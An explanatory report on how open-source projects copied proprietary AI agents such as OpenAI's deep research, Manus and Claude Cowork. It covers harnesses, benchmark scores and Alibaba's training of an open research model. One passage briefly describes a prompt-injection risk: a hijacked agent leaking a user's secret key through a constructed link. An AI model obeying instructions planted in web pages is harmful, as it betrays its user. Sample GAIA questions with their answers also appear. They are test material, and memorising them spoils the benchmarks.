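# Open-source copies of proprietary AI agents, and what they mean for a developer that holds features back

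## What has to be copied to reproduce an AI agent?

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a feature of ChatGPT that searches the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report with citations. Within two days Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, had put a free version online. In March MetaGPT released *OpenManus*, a free version of Manus, another agent, which then required an invitation code. The programmers of *OpenManus* say they built it in three hours.

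An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a series of actions, such as searches, clicks or commands, towards a goal that a person has set. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next, whereas a plain chatbot answers from what it learned in training. Companies sell agents as single products, but each has several parts. Some can be reproduced in an afternoon of programming, while others take a well-funded laboratory months. A claim that someone has copied an agent therefore means little unless it specifies which parts they rebuilt and which they borrowed.

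### The parts of an agent

An agent's reasoning happens in its model. OpenAI's deep research ran on a version of o3, a model that the company had not yet released on its own, according to *Introducing deep research* (2025). A model alone only turns text and images into more text. It can output a request for a search, but other software has to run the search.

That software is called the harness. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) defines it as a layer on top of the model that makes the model carry out actions and organises them into steps. Other writers call it a scaffold or an agentic framework. The harness gives the model its instructions, records what has happened, passes each action to the right tool, and stops when there is an answer or time runs out. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, claimed in July 2026 that changing the harness can affect performance more than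 switching the model.

The tools are the programs the harness can call, such as a search engine, a browser, a reader for PDFs and spreadsheets, and a sandbox for running Python code.

A copy also has to reproduce the training for the agent's particular job. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) outlines this training. OpenAI made new sets of browsing tasks, some with a known answer and some open-ended with a marking scheme, and used a second model to grade the attempts. Through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns good grades, the model learned to search, click, scroll, read files and combine information from many websites. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, discussed the method in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. The long-term guidance in that discussion was that such tuning will probably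 be critical to the most powerful agents.

The last part is the hosted service, which includes the servers, accounts, monthly quotas and staff who watch for abuse. Only some of OpenAI's safeguards for deep research were in this part. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some requests and to ignore malicious instructions planted on web pages. The software around the model stopped it from constructing arbitrary web addresses, so that a hijacked agent could not leak a user's secret key in a link. Monitoring for abuse depends on OpenAI running the service itself.

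*A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025) divides the field differently, sorting more than 80 systems by their models, tools, planning and how they put a report together. Those categories suit a comparison of designs, but who holds each part and what it cost them matter more for copying. By those measures, planning belongs partly with cheap software and partly with expensive training.

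### One question through the loop

Hugging Face illustrated the work of an agent with this question: which fruits in the 2008 painting "Embroidery from Uzbekistan" were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of the ocean liner later used as a floating prop in the film *The Last Voyage*? The answer has to list them clockwise by their position in the painting, starting from twelve o'clock.

The harness sends the question to the model together with a list of tools. The model makes a plan to find the ship, find its menu, identify the fruits in the picture and compare the two lists. It has to identify the ship before it can look for the menu. Next the model writes a search query about the making of the film. This query is only text until the harness recognises it as an action and passes it to the search tool. The harness then adds the results to the record that the model reads on its next turn.

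The model then reads the page, which may name the ship. If the page is about a different film, the model has to try again. The effect of training for the job is clearest here, since OpenAI's model had practised backtracking when a search failed. The model finds the menu and the picture through the same cycle of acting and observing, but it must be able to read images to use the picture. Finally, it removes the fruits that were not served at breakfast, puts the rest in order and writes its answer, and the harness ends the loop.

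An agent without the loop does badly. In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) tested an open project called Open Deep Research, a different program from Hugging Face's. The program wrote one search query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It got none of 60 hard questions right. The researchers then added a step that splits the question up, a search that repeats until the sub-questions have answers or time runs out, and a fixed format for the final answer. The new version got six right (10%). That is still poor, but the improvement came entirely from changes to the harness and its prompts.

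### Who can copy each part

| Part | Who can copy it | From what information | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Few can train an equal; anyone can rent one or download an open one | Published research; the developer keeps its data and weights | A very large training run, or a fee for each use |
| Harness | A competent programmer | The product's visible behaviour, research papers, earlier open projects | Hours to weeks of programming |
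| Tools | A competent programmer | Existing open code and commercial search services | Small for a text browser, larger for one that sees the page |
| Agent-specific training | Laboratories with data and computing power | The method in outline; the tasks and grades have to be made again | Months of work, graded tasks, computing |
| Hosted service | Companies with capital and staff | Whatever a customer can see | Servers, support and monitoring for as long as it runs |

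Copies appear quickly largely because copiers rent the language model. The installation notes for OpenManus tell users to connect it to a model of their choosing, because it has none of its own. A copier in this position has rebuilt the harness and pays someone else for the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents under the same conditions, tested Hugging Face's harness on 165 questions with several rented models. GPT-5 answered 62.8% correctly for $360, while Claude Opus 4 cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% correctly. The smaller o4-mini answered 55.8% correctly for $185. These runs cost between about $1 and $10 a question.

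Those models differ by seven percentage points. Changing the harness can make a larger difference, at least for agents that operate a computer. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that o3 completed between 9.1% and 23.0% of tasks alone, depending on how many steps it could take, and 56.0% inside a harness called Agent S2.5. This supports Mozilla's claim about the importance of the layer, but harnesses of this type may add a second trained model that finds the right spot on the screen to click, so the gain may not all come from ordinary software. Also, the comparison on Hugging Face's harness included only strong models, so it is weak evidence of how a weak model would perform there.

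Training is harder to reproduce. XLANG Lab looked at UI-TARS and OpenCUA, then the most successful computer-use models with published technical details, and attributed their success mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. Too few such recordings were public, so a rival could know exactly how these models were trained and still lack the data to repeat the process. But once one laboratory pays to train a model and releases it, everyone else needs only to download it and have the hardware to run it. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released Tongyi DeepResearch, a model made for deep research, in this way. It rose to the top of Hugging Face's download list, according to McConnon's *Deep research on a dime*.

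### Open source and open weights

The Hugging Face harness and the Alibaba model are open in different ways, though people call both "open source". Open-source software comes as readable code, under a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. A model with open weights comes as a file of parameters, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download and run it, usually without seeing the data it was trained on.

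The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than that before it will call a model open source. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists what a person needs to modify an AI system: the software that prepared the dataset, the software that trained the system, the trained parameters, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. The same report mentions a fuller release by a Swiss public consortium, which published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

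Someone who has only an agent's weights can run it and train it further, but can't repeat the original training or find out what went into it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that users in this position inherit the original developer's decisions and may be unable to audit or secure the model fully. These limits matter to anyone who wants to understand the system, but much less to someone who only wants the feature.

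### Three meanings of "copied"

In the loosest sense, an agent is a copy if it has the same functions as the original. It takes a question, browses the web and returns a report, and a short demonstration is enough to show this.

In a stricter sense, reproducing an agent means building a copy that gets the same score on a test. Three tests come up repeatedly in the history of these agents.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 466 questions that are simple to understand but tedious to answer. One is to find the enrolment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90, and all the answers are short enough for a program to mark. The questions have three levels of difficulty. The easiest need about five steps at most, and the hardest can need any number.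 People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15% correctly.

BrowseComp is OpenAI's test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The question writers started with an answer and chose properties that together fit only that answer. Allabadi and colleagues quote a question that asks the agent to identify a short-lived 1990s television series from the backgrounds of three of its actors: one born in Tennessee, one an immigrant from the Caribbean, and one the child of a long-serving law enforcement officer. For each question, the writer checked that another person could not solve it within ten minutes and that the models available at the time could not solve it either.

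OSWorld-Verified tests how well AI agents complete tasks in real desktop software. A typical task is to change the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. XLANG Lab released this version in July 2025 after addressing more than 300 reported problems in the original, including websites that had changed and marking that was too strict. In the spacing task, for example, an agent should get full marks whether the blank line between the paragraphs is single- or double-spaced. People complete about 72% of the tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a separate test with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, so scores on the two tests are not comparable.

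Equal benchmark scores are limited evidence that a copy is as capable as the original. OpenAI reported 67.36% on GAIA for a single attempt per question and 72.57% for the consensus of 64 attempts, so a copier can choose which score to match. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and it blocked several websites to keep its agent from reading them. A rival without such blocks could score higher without being more capable. A tie also shows little when every system fails. Proprietary systems from Anthropic and Google scored zero on the 60 BrowseComp questions that Open Deep Research failed.

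In the strictest sense, a copy must work as reliably as the original for ordinary users. Hugging Face's public demonstration did not meet that standard. Users complained of queues of more than a hundred people, and some waited about an hour only to get an error message. In one case the agent had gathered 419,624 tokens (fragments of words) for a model that could take 128,000. The error came from OpenAI's interface, which shows that the demonstration was running on an OpenAI model. OpenAI warned at launch that its own product could also make mistakes, such as inventing facts or treating rumour as authoritative. None of the three tests would detect a long queue or a crashed session. Mozilla's developer survey, a rough substitute, found that 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put them into production, against 63% for closed ones. SlashData, the firm that ran the survey, blamed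 missing infrastructure more than the quality of the models. The figures cover open models in general, so they are only suggestive about agents.

### Autonomous features and ways of holding them back

A feature is autonomous if it lets the system take a series of actions without a person approving each one. Deep research is autonomous because the user can walk away while it works, but a button that runs a single web search hardly is. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a developer can give a product more or less of it.

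A developer can hold such a feature back most completely by not building it, but it can also build the feature and keep it inside the company. OpenAI's rules of February 2025 allowed it to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, it rated "medium" or lower, but it could keep developing those rated "high". It rated deep research "medium".

Limiting access to a feature is milder than withholding it entirely. OpenAI first offered deep research only to subscribers on its Pro plan, with up to 100 queries a month. Pro subscribers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area got it three days later, and subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan got it on 25 February. OpenAI said that it wanted to do further safety checks before the wider release, and that the feature used a great deal of computing power. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a delay is due to caution and how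 much to a shortage of servers. In the meantime, any Pro subscriber could see what the feature did and describe it to others.

A developer can also release the feature to everybody and require the agent to ask before it acts, which in theory leaves the decision to the user. However, Mozilla reports that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time, which suggests that many have stopped reading what they approve.

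## How were deep research and Manus copied within days?

Hugging Face published its copy of deep research, with the code, on 4 February 2025. The programmers had given themselves 24 hours but probably ran over, since their announcement called the work a "24h+" sprint. They could work this fast because they wrote little from scratch. They already had a library for building agents, took their browsing and file-reading tools from Microsoft, and paid to use OpenAI's model.

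### What Hugging Face set out to copy

According to Hugging Face, deep research could run on any of the models OpenAI offered, such as 4o, o1 or o3. The team wrote that powerful open models, such as DeepSeek's R1, were already free to download, but that OpenAI had disclosed little about its harness. So they set out to reproduce the harness and publish it.

This plan left out the browsing training that OpenAI had given its model, but the team still had good reason to expect a lot from a harness. In a comparison they had made shortly before, putting leading models inside a simple harness raised scores by up to 60 percentage points. GPT-4 on its own scored less than 7% on GAIA's validation set, the part of the test with public answers.

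The Hugging Face team also had a target, because OpenAI had published its GAIA scores, including 47.6% on the hardest level. The team had already been working with GAIA, so they could measure their progress within the day. That would have been much harder if OpenAI had shown only sample reports.

They didn't expect to match OpenAI that quickly. They called deep research "a massive achievement" and wrote that an open reproduction would take time. They thought they would need a browser like the one in Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, which works from images of the page and can click on things. They started with a text-only browser because it was simple.

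### Putting the parts together

The copy was based on smolagents, Hugging Face's own library for building agents. The library is small, with about 1,000 lines of code for its agent logic, according to *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026). Aymeric Roucher also led the work on the copy.

Hugging Face took its tools from Magentic-One, an agent system by Microsoft Research. It used a text-based web browser and a program that reads common file formats, and changed neither much. The team said they wanted the highest performance with the least complexity. They put off improvements such as a vision-based browser and support for more file formats.

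Gulati (2025), a programmer, installed the copy the next day and published much of its set-up in *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*. The copy had two agents. A manager agent planned the work and could read files but not browse, so it passed questions about the web to a search agent. The search agent could run searches, open and scroll through pages, find phrases on them, look for archived copies and read files. The manager could take at most 12 steps and the search agent at most 20, and each revised its plan every four steps.

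Much of the remaining work was writing instructions in plain English, which didn't require seeing OpenAI's code. The programmers told the manager agent to send the search agent full sentences with plenty of context, rather than the few keywords a person might type into Google. They told the search agent it could ask for clarification if it needed more information.

Other companies provided the rest. A paid service called SerpApi ran the Google searches, and an open-source library called LiteLLM connected the harness to the model. LiteLLM works with more than 100 models through one interface, so a user could switch models by changing a name in the code.

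Gulati tried the copy on one GAIA question, about the species of fish in *Finding Nemo*. The task was to give the five-digit postcodes of the places where the US Geological Survey had recorded this fish as a non-native species before 2020. The manager planned to identify the species, have the search agent find the survey's records, extract the places, look up their postcodes and format them. The run took 2 minutes and 24 seconds and gave the correct answer, 34689. It used about 48,000 tokens and cost about six cents with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. At the time, OpenAI sold deep research only to subscribers paying $200 a month. One correct answer is little evidence of accuracy, but it shows that an outsider could run the copy on his own computer for very little money.

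He needed some skill to get that far. The list of required packages left out smolagents itself, and the copy depended on changes Hugging Face had not yet released, so he had to install a particular unreleased version. Two people who commented under Hugging Face's announcement also got errors when they tried to run the code, and one of them hadn't managed to run it at all. Within two days of OpenAI's launch, the copy was available to programmers who were willing to fix the installation, while everyone else had only the overloaded public demonstration.

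### Actions written as code

Hugging Face's main design choice was to have the model write its actions as short Python programs. Many harnesses use JSON instead, a text format for structured data. The model names one tool and its inputs, then has to wait for the result before making the next request. A single Python program can call several tools, repeat a step for each item in a list and keep the results for later.

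The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* gives the example of finding the price of a smartphone in several countries. An agent that uses JSON looks up the exchange rate, price and tax as separate actions for each country. An agent that writes code can put all of this in one loop and run it as a single step.

Hugging Face relied on Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that actions written as code need about 30% fewer steps on average. Fewer steps mean fewer calls to the model, which are usually the largest cost of running an agent, and the team estimated that this makes an agent about 30% cheaper to run. They expected better answers too, since models see a great deal of code in training. Code also makes it easier to store results for reuse. If the agent finds a picture it will need four steps later, it can save the picture as a variable. With JSON,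 the model has to name the picture and keep track of the fact that it is still available.

In the set-up that Gulati published, only the manager wrote programs, while the search agent made ordinary tool calls one at a time. That division makes some sense, because the manager has to combine results and the search agent mostly reads one page after another. Running whatever program a model writes is also risky. The programmers limited the manager to a list of approved Python libraries, and Roucher describes several kinds of sandbox in which later versions of smolagents can run the code.

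### What the copy scored

Hugging Face published these scores on the GAIA validation set. The last column converts them into questions.

| System | Score | Correct answers out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's copy with actions in JSON | 33% | about 54 |
| Magentic-One | about 46% | about 76 |
| Hugging Face's copy with actions in code | 55.15% | 91 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 67.36% | about 111 |

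Before the copy, Magentic-One had the best score of any system with an open harness, about 21 points behind OpenAI. The copy scored about nine points higher than Magentic-One, which closed roughly 43% of the gap (9.15 divided by 21.36) and left about 12 points. That is a lot for a day or two of work, but the starting point, which Microsoft's researchers had reached before deep research existed, was already two-thirds of OpenAI's score.

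Hugging Face's team put most of its nine-point gain over Magentic-One down to writing actions as code, because the score fell to 33% when they switched the same set-up to JSON. That drop may overstate the benefit of code, since the JSON version scored 13 points below Magentic-One, whose tools it had borrowed. The team may have tuned its instructions for code and only swapped the format for the comparison, in which case a carefully built JSON version would have scored higher. The team also did not state which model produced Magentic-One's 46%. If it was an older one, part of the gain came from the newer model.

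People also helped with some of the questions. Many GAIA questions come with a file. Hugging Face's team explained in *Open Deep Research*, the instructions published with the code, that they had opened each single-page PDF or spreadsheet on a Mac, taken a screenshot and saved it next to the original. The harness then loaded the screenshot instead of the file. The team said a program could do this step and published the altered files so others could repeat the test. The shortcut was minor, but an ordinary user who gives the agent a spreadsheet doesn't get this help, and the team reported no score without it.

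The 55.15% score also depended on a closed model, OpenAI's o1. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Replicate OpenAI’s Hot New AI Tool in 24 Hours* that Roucher told Ars Technica the agent "worked well" with o1. Hugging Face's instructions make o1 the default and tell users to get a key from OpenAI. OpenAI then limited o1 to developers whose accounts had reached its third tier, so anyone who wanted to reproduce the published score had to be an established OpenAI customer.

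Some press coverage missed this. The Decoder wrote that Hugging Face relied on available open-source language models while OpenAI used its own o3, and took the result as a sign that the gap between open and proprietary AI might be closing faster than expected. The mistake is understandable because the team talked about DeepSeek's R1 and hoped that people would one day run such an agent at home with any model they liked. But the team listed tests with open models as work still to be done. The result was evidence about open harnesses but could not show how an open model would perform.

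Tangermann exaggerated in a different way. He claimed in his headline that the researchers had replicated the tool, and he wrote that the copy could "trade blows" with the original, although he reported the 12-point difference in the same article. He concluded that OpenAI's tools had become highly replaceable. This is fair for the harness but not for the model, since the copy still ran on an OpenAI model. Roucher predicted that open-R1, Hugging Face's own reproduction of DeepSeek's model, might soon work even better than o1.

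### Other copies, and two products that came earlier

Hugging Face noted that other open versions appeared that week while its team was still working, each using different libraries for browsing, storing what it found and calling a model. A developer who goes by dzhng wrote one in fewer than 500 lines of code, and Jina AI, a company that makes search software, built another. Several versions built in different ways suggest that the basic design was within reach of many programmers, and that Hugging Face's two-day copy did not depend on unusual skill or on smolagents.

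The Decoder also counted a version by the developer assafelovic. His open-source project, gpt-researcher, dates from 2023, so it can't have started as a copy of OpenAI's 2025 product. It counts as a copy only in the loose sense that it does the same kind of work. People came to see it as an alternative once OpenAI had made the idea famous.

Google was also ahead of OpenAI, releasing a feature with the same name, Deep Research, in its Gemini assistant in December 2024. Gulati saw no significant attempts to replicate it. This is one observer's impression, written a day after Hugging Face's announcement, and he could have missed small projects. If he was right, programmers had nearly two months to copy Google's feature and mostly didn't try.

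Most of the parts were available in December, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI's launch gave copiers more to work with, above all a high score on a public test. It also came two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when many people were keen to show that free software could compete with expensive products. Nobody has tested these explanations, and others are possible. Still, how soon a copy appears depends partly on whether anyone wants to make one. The two-day figure comes from a product that was getting a lot of attention, so it would be a mistake to expect every feature to be copied that quickly.

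### OpenManus

Manus, a more general agent than deep research, launched in March 2025. *OpenManus* followed within days, and its selling point was that users didn't need an invitation.

In an early version of the project's description, MetaGPT's programmers wrote that four team members had built it in three hours. In a later version they wrote, more exactly, that they had launched the prototype within three hours and were still building. They called the prototype "a simple implementation" and kept adding to it for months.

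The OpenManus team had existing public code to start from. Its members came from MetaGPT, an open framework for agents. They thanked the browser-use project, an open library that lets a model operate a web browser, and credited Anthropic's published computer-use code with providing basic support. They also thanked OpenHands, an open agent for programming.

To use *OpenManus*, a person installs it, copies a sample settings file, adds a key for a language model and starts the program with one command. They then type what they want done. The sample settings use OpenAI's GPT-4o for both text and images.

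SourcePulse's *OpenManus by FoundationAgents* lists what the project later included. The agent could control a real browser through Playwright, a standard browser automation tool, and connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A third mode had several agents work together, though MetaGPT described it as unstable.

According to *Manus Autonomous AI Agent*, an independent analysis posted on GitHub, Manus worked in a loop, analysing the situation, planning, carrying out an action and observing the result. It kept notes on its progress in files that it could consult during long tasks. The analysis suggests open software for each of these functions, with Playwright handling the web, Docker providing an isolated environment for running code, and LangChain coordinating the steps. For the model, it suggests CodeActAgent, a version of an open model from the French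 company Mistral.

According to the same analysis, which cites the team's chief scientist, Manus was built on existing foundation models rather than one the company had trained from scratch. This made it a different kind of target from deep research, where Hugging Face's programmers could not pay to use the model that OpenAI had trained for browsing. Manus, like *OpenManus*, was built on other organisations' models, so more of what distinguished it was in its harness, its instructions and any adjustments the company had made to the models.

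Building a copy in three hours doesn't show that it equaled Manus. According to the analysis, replication is technically feasible, but matching the reliability of Manus will require careful instructions and extensive testing. MetaGPT's description of the project includes a demonstration video but no benchmark score, so it shows a program with the same general functions as Manus but not how often that program succeeded. CAMEL-AI, another open-source group, released a similar open agent, OWL, in the same month.

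The *OpenManus* team at MetaGPT also began a second project, OpenManus-RL, with researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to tune models for agent work through reinforcement learning. One of the methods they named is GRPO, in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from how the attempts compare. They announced the project as a continuing collaboration and did not claim to have built it in three hours, as they had for OpenManus.

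### Claude Cowork and OpenAI Dots

The pattern returned in 2026, but by then many more open agents existed, so a new product could have open "alternatives" without anyone copying it.

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026. *Cowork* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a version of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, for work other than programming. It can read and change files on the user's computer and carry out multi-step tasks. At first it was available only to subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month, and only on Apple computers, according to *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026). Willison had long argued that Claude Code was already a general agent, since it could help with almost anything a computer can do through code or typed commands. He thought the main thing it lacked was an interface for people who don't program.

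VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* reported that, according to company insiders, the team built all of Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. If the original took only about ten days, a copy within days is less surprising than it was with deep research.

A group called DevAgentForge released one of the first open-source copies of Claude Cowork within days of the launch, according to AI Insight Log's *Open‑Source Clone of Claude Cowork Breaks Limits and Enables Model Swapping*. The code was new and also ran on non-Apple computers, but it was a graphical wrapper around Claude Code. DevAgentForge had copied the layer that Anthropic had just added and kept Anthropic's own agent underneath. Users could connect any other model that accepted requests in Anthropic's format.

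OpenWork was also new, and it depended less on Anthropic. ben_talent introduced it that January in *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, as a system "inspired by claude cowork". One reader pointed out that the project was two days old. It ran on top of OpenCode, an existing open agent for programmers, and its developer called it basically another graphical interface for OpenCode. He had wanted a way for himself and his wife to run tasks on their home server without typing commands. Another reader wrote that he had thought of the same idea that morning and had a working version after half a day.

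Several limits came up in the discussion under the post. OpenWork could not yet use models that run on the user's own computer. One reader found it too technical for office workers, and the developer agreed. Another pointed out that it wasn't open source, because the code had no licence, and the developer then added one. A sceptic thought that Cowork was "a feature built upon a foundation" and that cloning the feature alone was not the same. OpenWork also had a foundation, which other people had built earlier.

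The project lasted longer than that sceptic might have expected. Y Combinator's *OpenWork* shows that it became a company, founded by Ben Shafii, and that three months after launch it claimed 14,000 GitHub stars, which are roughly like bookmarks. By then users could choose from more than 50 model providers. The project's own description, Different AI's *OpenWork*, still names OpenCode as the software that powers it.

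Eigent is a clearer case of an older project given a new label. According to the directory entry *Eigent*, its developers released the code on 29 July 2025, more than five months before Anthropic launched Cowork. The program uses CAMEL-AI's framework and splits a large task among several agents that work at the same time. According to Product Hunt's *Eigent* (2026), it appeared on that site for new products on 16 January 2026, four days after Cowork's launch, under the name "Open Source Cowork on Desktop". Eigent AI has since described it as a free alternative to Claude Cowork and to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Anyone who compared only the launch dates would wrongly conclude that someone had copied Cowork in four days.

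Lists of alternatives make it easier to mistake older agents for copies. Kulpinski's *Open Source Claude Cowork Alternatives* lists AutoGPT first, though programmers were already using it in 2023. Such a list helps people find free software for a job, but it can't show how fast people copy new products.

Anthropic was widening access in the same weeks. Willison added on 16 January that subscribers on the $20 plan could now use Cowork, and Anthropic released a Windows version on 10 February. So some of what the copies offered, such as a lower price and support for other computers, was unavailable from Anthropic for only days or weeks.

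OpenAI's Dots, a more recent example, are always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across several apps. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reported that OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026. They use the company's GPT-6 Astra model and run on their own computers in the cloud. Users can assign them work through Slack or Teams, and they can do tasks such as updating a sales proposal when the customer's needs change.

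OpenAlternative's *Codync* lists the open project Codync as an alternative to Dots. Codync's code was about seven months old in October 2026, so work on it began roughly half a year before OpenAI announced Dots. It offers similar functions. Its bots remember earlier conversations, run tasks on a schedule and ask for approval on the user's phone before they change a file. But Codync has no agent of its own. It runs Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and about 40 others on the user's computer through the user's existing accounts, and people who choose a commercial agent still pay for it.

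## How long did open systems take to match deep research in quality?

By September 2025, seven and a half months after OpenAI launched deep research, an open model had matched it on several short-answer tests. Open systems took about eleven months to match its written reports on one measure, and it is unclear whether their citations were as good. OpenAI had released stronger models in the meantime. Most of these scores come from the companies that built the systems.

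### Three changes to an early harness

Hugging Face took two days to build a copy that came within 12 points of OpenAI on GAIA. But another early harness, developer Nick Camara's Open Deep Research, answered none of 60 BrowseComp questions correctly. Allabadi and colleagues raised its score to six by splitting up the question, repeating the search and fixing the format of the answer.

The model split up a question by picking out its most specific details, such as names and dates, and writing sub-questions about them. For the question about the television series, it could look for each actor separately. The program sent each sub-question to the search engine three times, because the rankings kept changing, and read the three pages that came up most often. The model then assessed the results and either added sub-questions or stopped. Its final answer had to include an explanation, a short exact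 answer and a confidence score.

The researchers then removed one change at a time and tested each version on 20 of the questions. The full program answered five correctly. It answered one without the sub-questions, one without the adaptive search, and none without the fixed format. The last result probably reflects the marking more than the quality of the research, since BrowseComp requires a short, exact answer. The Anthropic and Google systems often lost marks for writing long reports, so their zeros are weak evidence that they couldn't find the answers.

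A test of 60 questions can reveal only large differences. Six correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 5% to 20%, and a system that gets none right could still have a true rate of up to 5%. If the old and new versions were equally good, a six-to-zero result would occur only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain. The new version scored 20% on the 60 questions the researchers had used to develop it, twice its score on the test questions, so they may have fitted it too closely to the development questions.

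They also had little money to spend, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, and stopped each attempt after three and a half minutes, compared with OpenAI's half-hour. The limit cut off 15 of the 60 test questions. Allabadi and colleagues note that OpenAI's results on the full BrowseComp ranged from roughly 10% to 51.5%, depending on how much computing it used. The gap between 10% and 51.5% therefore can't show how much worse the open design was.

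### Different models with the same documents

A fairer comparison gives every model the same search engine and the same pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *BrowseComp-Plus*, from the BrowseComp questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing ones. The 830 remaining questions share a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, many of them misleading pages on related subjects.

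Each model searched this collection and received up to the first 512 tokens of each of the five best matches. The table gives results with the strongest search program tested.

| Model | Availability | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 70.12% | 21.7 |
| o3 | Closed | 63.49% | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | Open weights | 42.89% | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36.14% | 10.2 |
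| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 35.42% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 28.67% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open weights | 10.36% | 0.9 |
| Search-R1-32B | Open weights | 10.36% | 1.7 |

OpenAI built deep research on a version of o3, so o3 is the closest model in this comparison to the original product. In August 2025, the best open model in the comparison, gpt-oss-120B, scored about 21 points lower than o3. OpenAI also made gpt-oss-120B, so its score is not evidence that outsiders had caught up, though it did beat the closed models from Anthropic and Google.

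Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, made fewer than one search per question on average, although it was instructed to use the search tool. Its main weakness was searching. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, they answered 83.25% and 93.49% of the questions correctly, which narrowed the gap between them from 25 points to 10. Some of the remaining gap had little to do with reasoning, because the documents for 50 questions were too long for Qwen3-32B to process.

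Searching more persistently seems to help a great deal. The smaller gpt-oss-20B made about two searches per question on its low-effort setting and got 13.37% right. On high effort, it made about 24 searches and got 34.58% right. It also reasoned for longer, so the extra searches may not explain the whole gain. Training alone doesn't guarantee strong results. Search-R1, a Qwen model taught to search through reinforcement learning, did no better here than Qwen3-32B.

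The search program in the harness also affected the score. GPT-5 scored 55.90% with an older program that matches words and 70.12% with one that compares meanings. The second was an open model from Alibaba, so a copier could gain those 14 points for the cost of running it.

### How Alibaba trained an open model to search

Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a full training process. The main difficulty was getting data, because ordinary web text rarely shows anyone working through a long search, and paying people to write out such searches is slow and expensive. So the researchers used language models to produce the questions and the worked examples.

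They started from one of Alibaba's own open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. It has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, so it needs fairly little compute to run. At this stage it could continue a text but had no particular tendency to use tools.

The next stage, which the researchers call mid-training, gave the model that habit. The model still learned to predict the next token, as in its original training, but now from a large set of synthetic examples in which an agent breaks up a problem, draws conclusions from messy search results, or chooses between several possible next steps. The researchers began with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and later raised the limit to 128,000 so that long searches would fit in full. They mixed in some ordinary text to preserve the model's general language ability.

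Alibaba then needed hard questions with known answers. Its software collected facts from the web, linked them in a network, and wrote questions about small parts of that network. It made the questions harder by blurring details, for example by merging things with similar attributes, so that an agent has to work out which person or place a question refers to before looking anything up. Unlike BrowseComp's human writers, Alibaba could produce such questions automatically and in bulk.

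The researchers had strong open models attempt these questions and kept only the good attempts, including every reasoning step, action and search result. They then trained their own model to imitate those attempts. This is called distillation, and it is more contentious when the imitated model is a rival's closed one.

Imitation gave the model a reliable routine. In the last main stage, reinforcement learning, it tried questions for itself, using tools to search, open pages, run Python, look up academic papers and read files. An attempt earned 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training used a version of GRPO, the method that the OpenManus-RL team had also named, and scored each attempt against the others at the same question:

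advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the group

If the model tries a question eight times and succeeds twice, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The researchers therefore kept removing questions that had become too easy and adding ones the model could now sometimes solve.

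If a search fails because a website is down, the model might learn to avoid a good action. To prevent this, the researchers saved earlier results, retried failed requests and kept backup search services. They first tested their methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia, which was cheaper than using the live web. They also excluded some failed attempts from training, such as those that reached the length limit before giving an answer, because training on all of them could make the model collapse. They then averaged the parameters of several versions of the model that had different strengths.

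They concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. This fits how slowly trained copies arrived, since the basic algorithm was public but each rival had to build its own questions and practice environment.

### The lag on short answers

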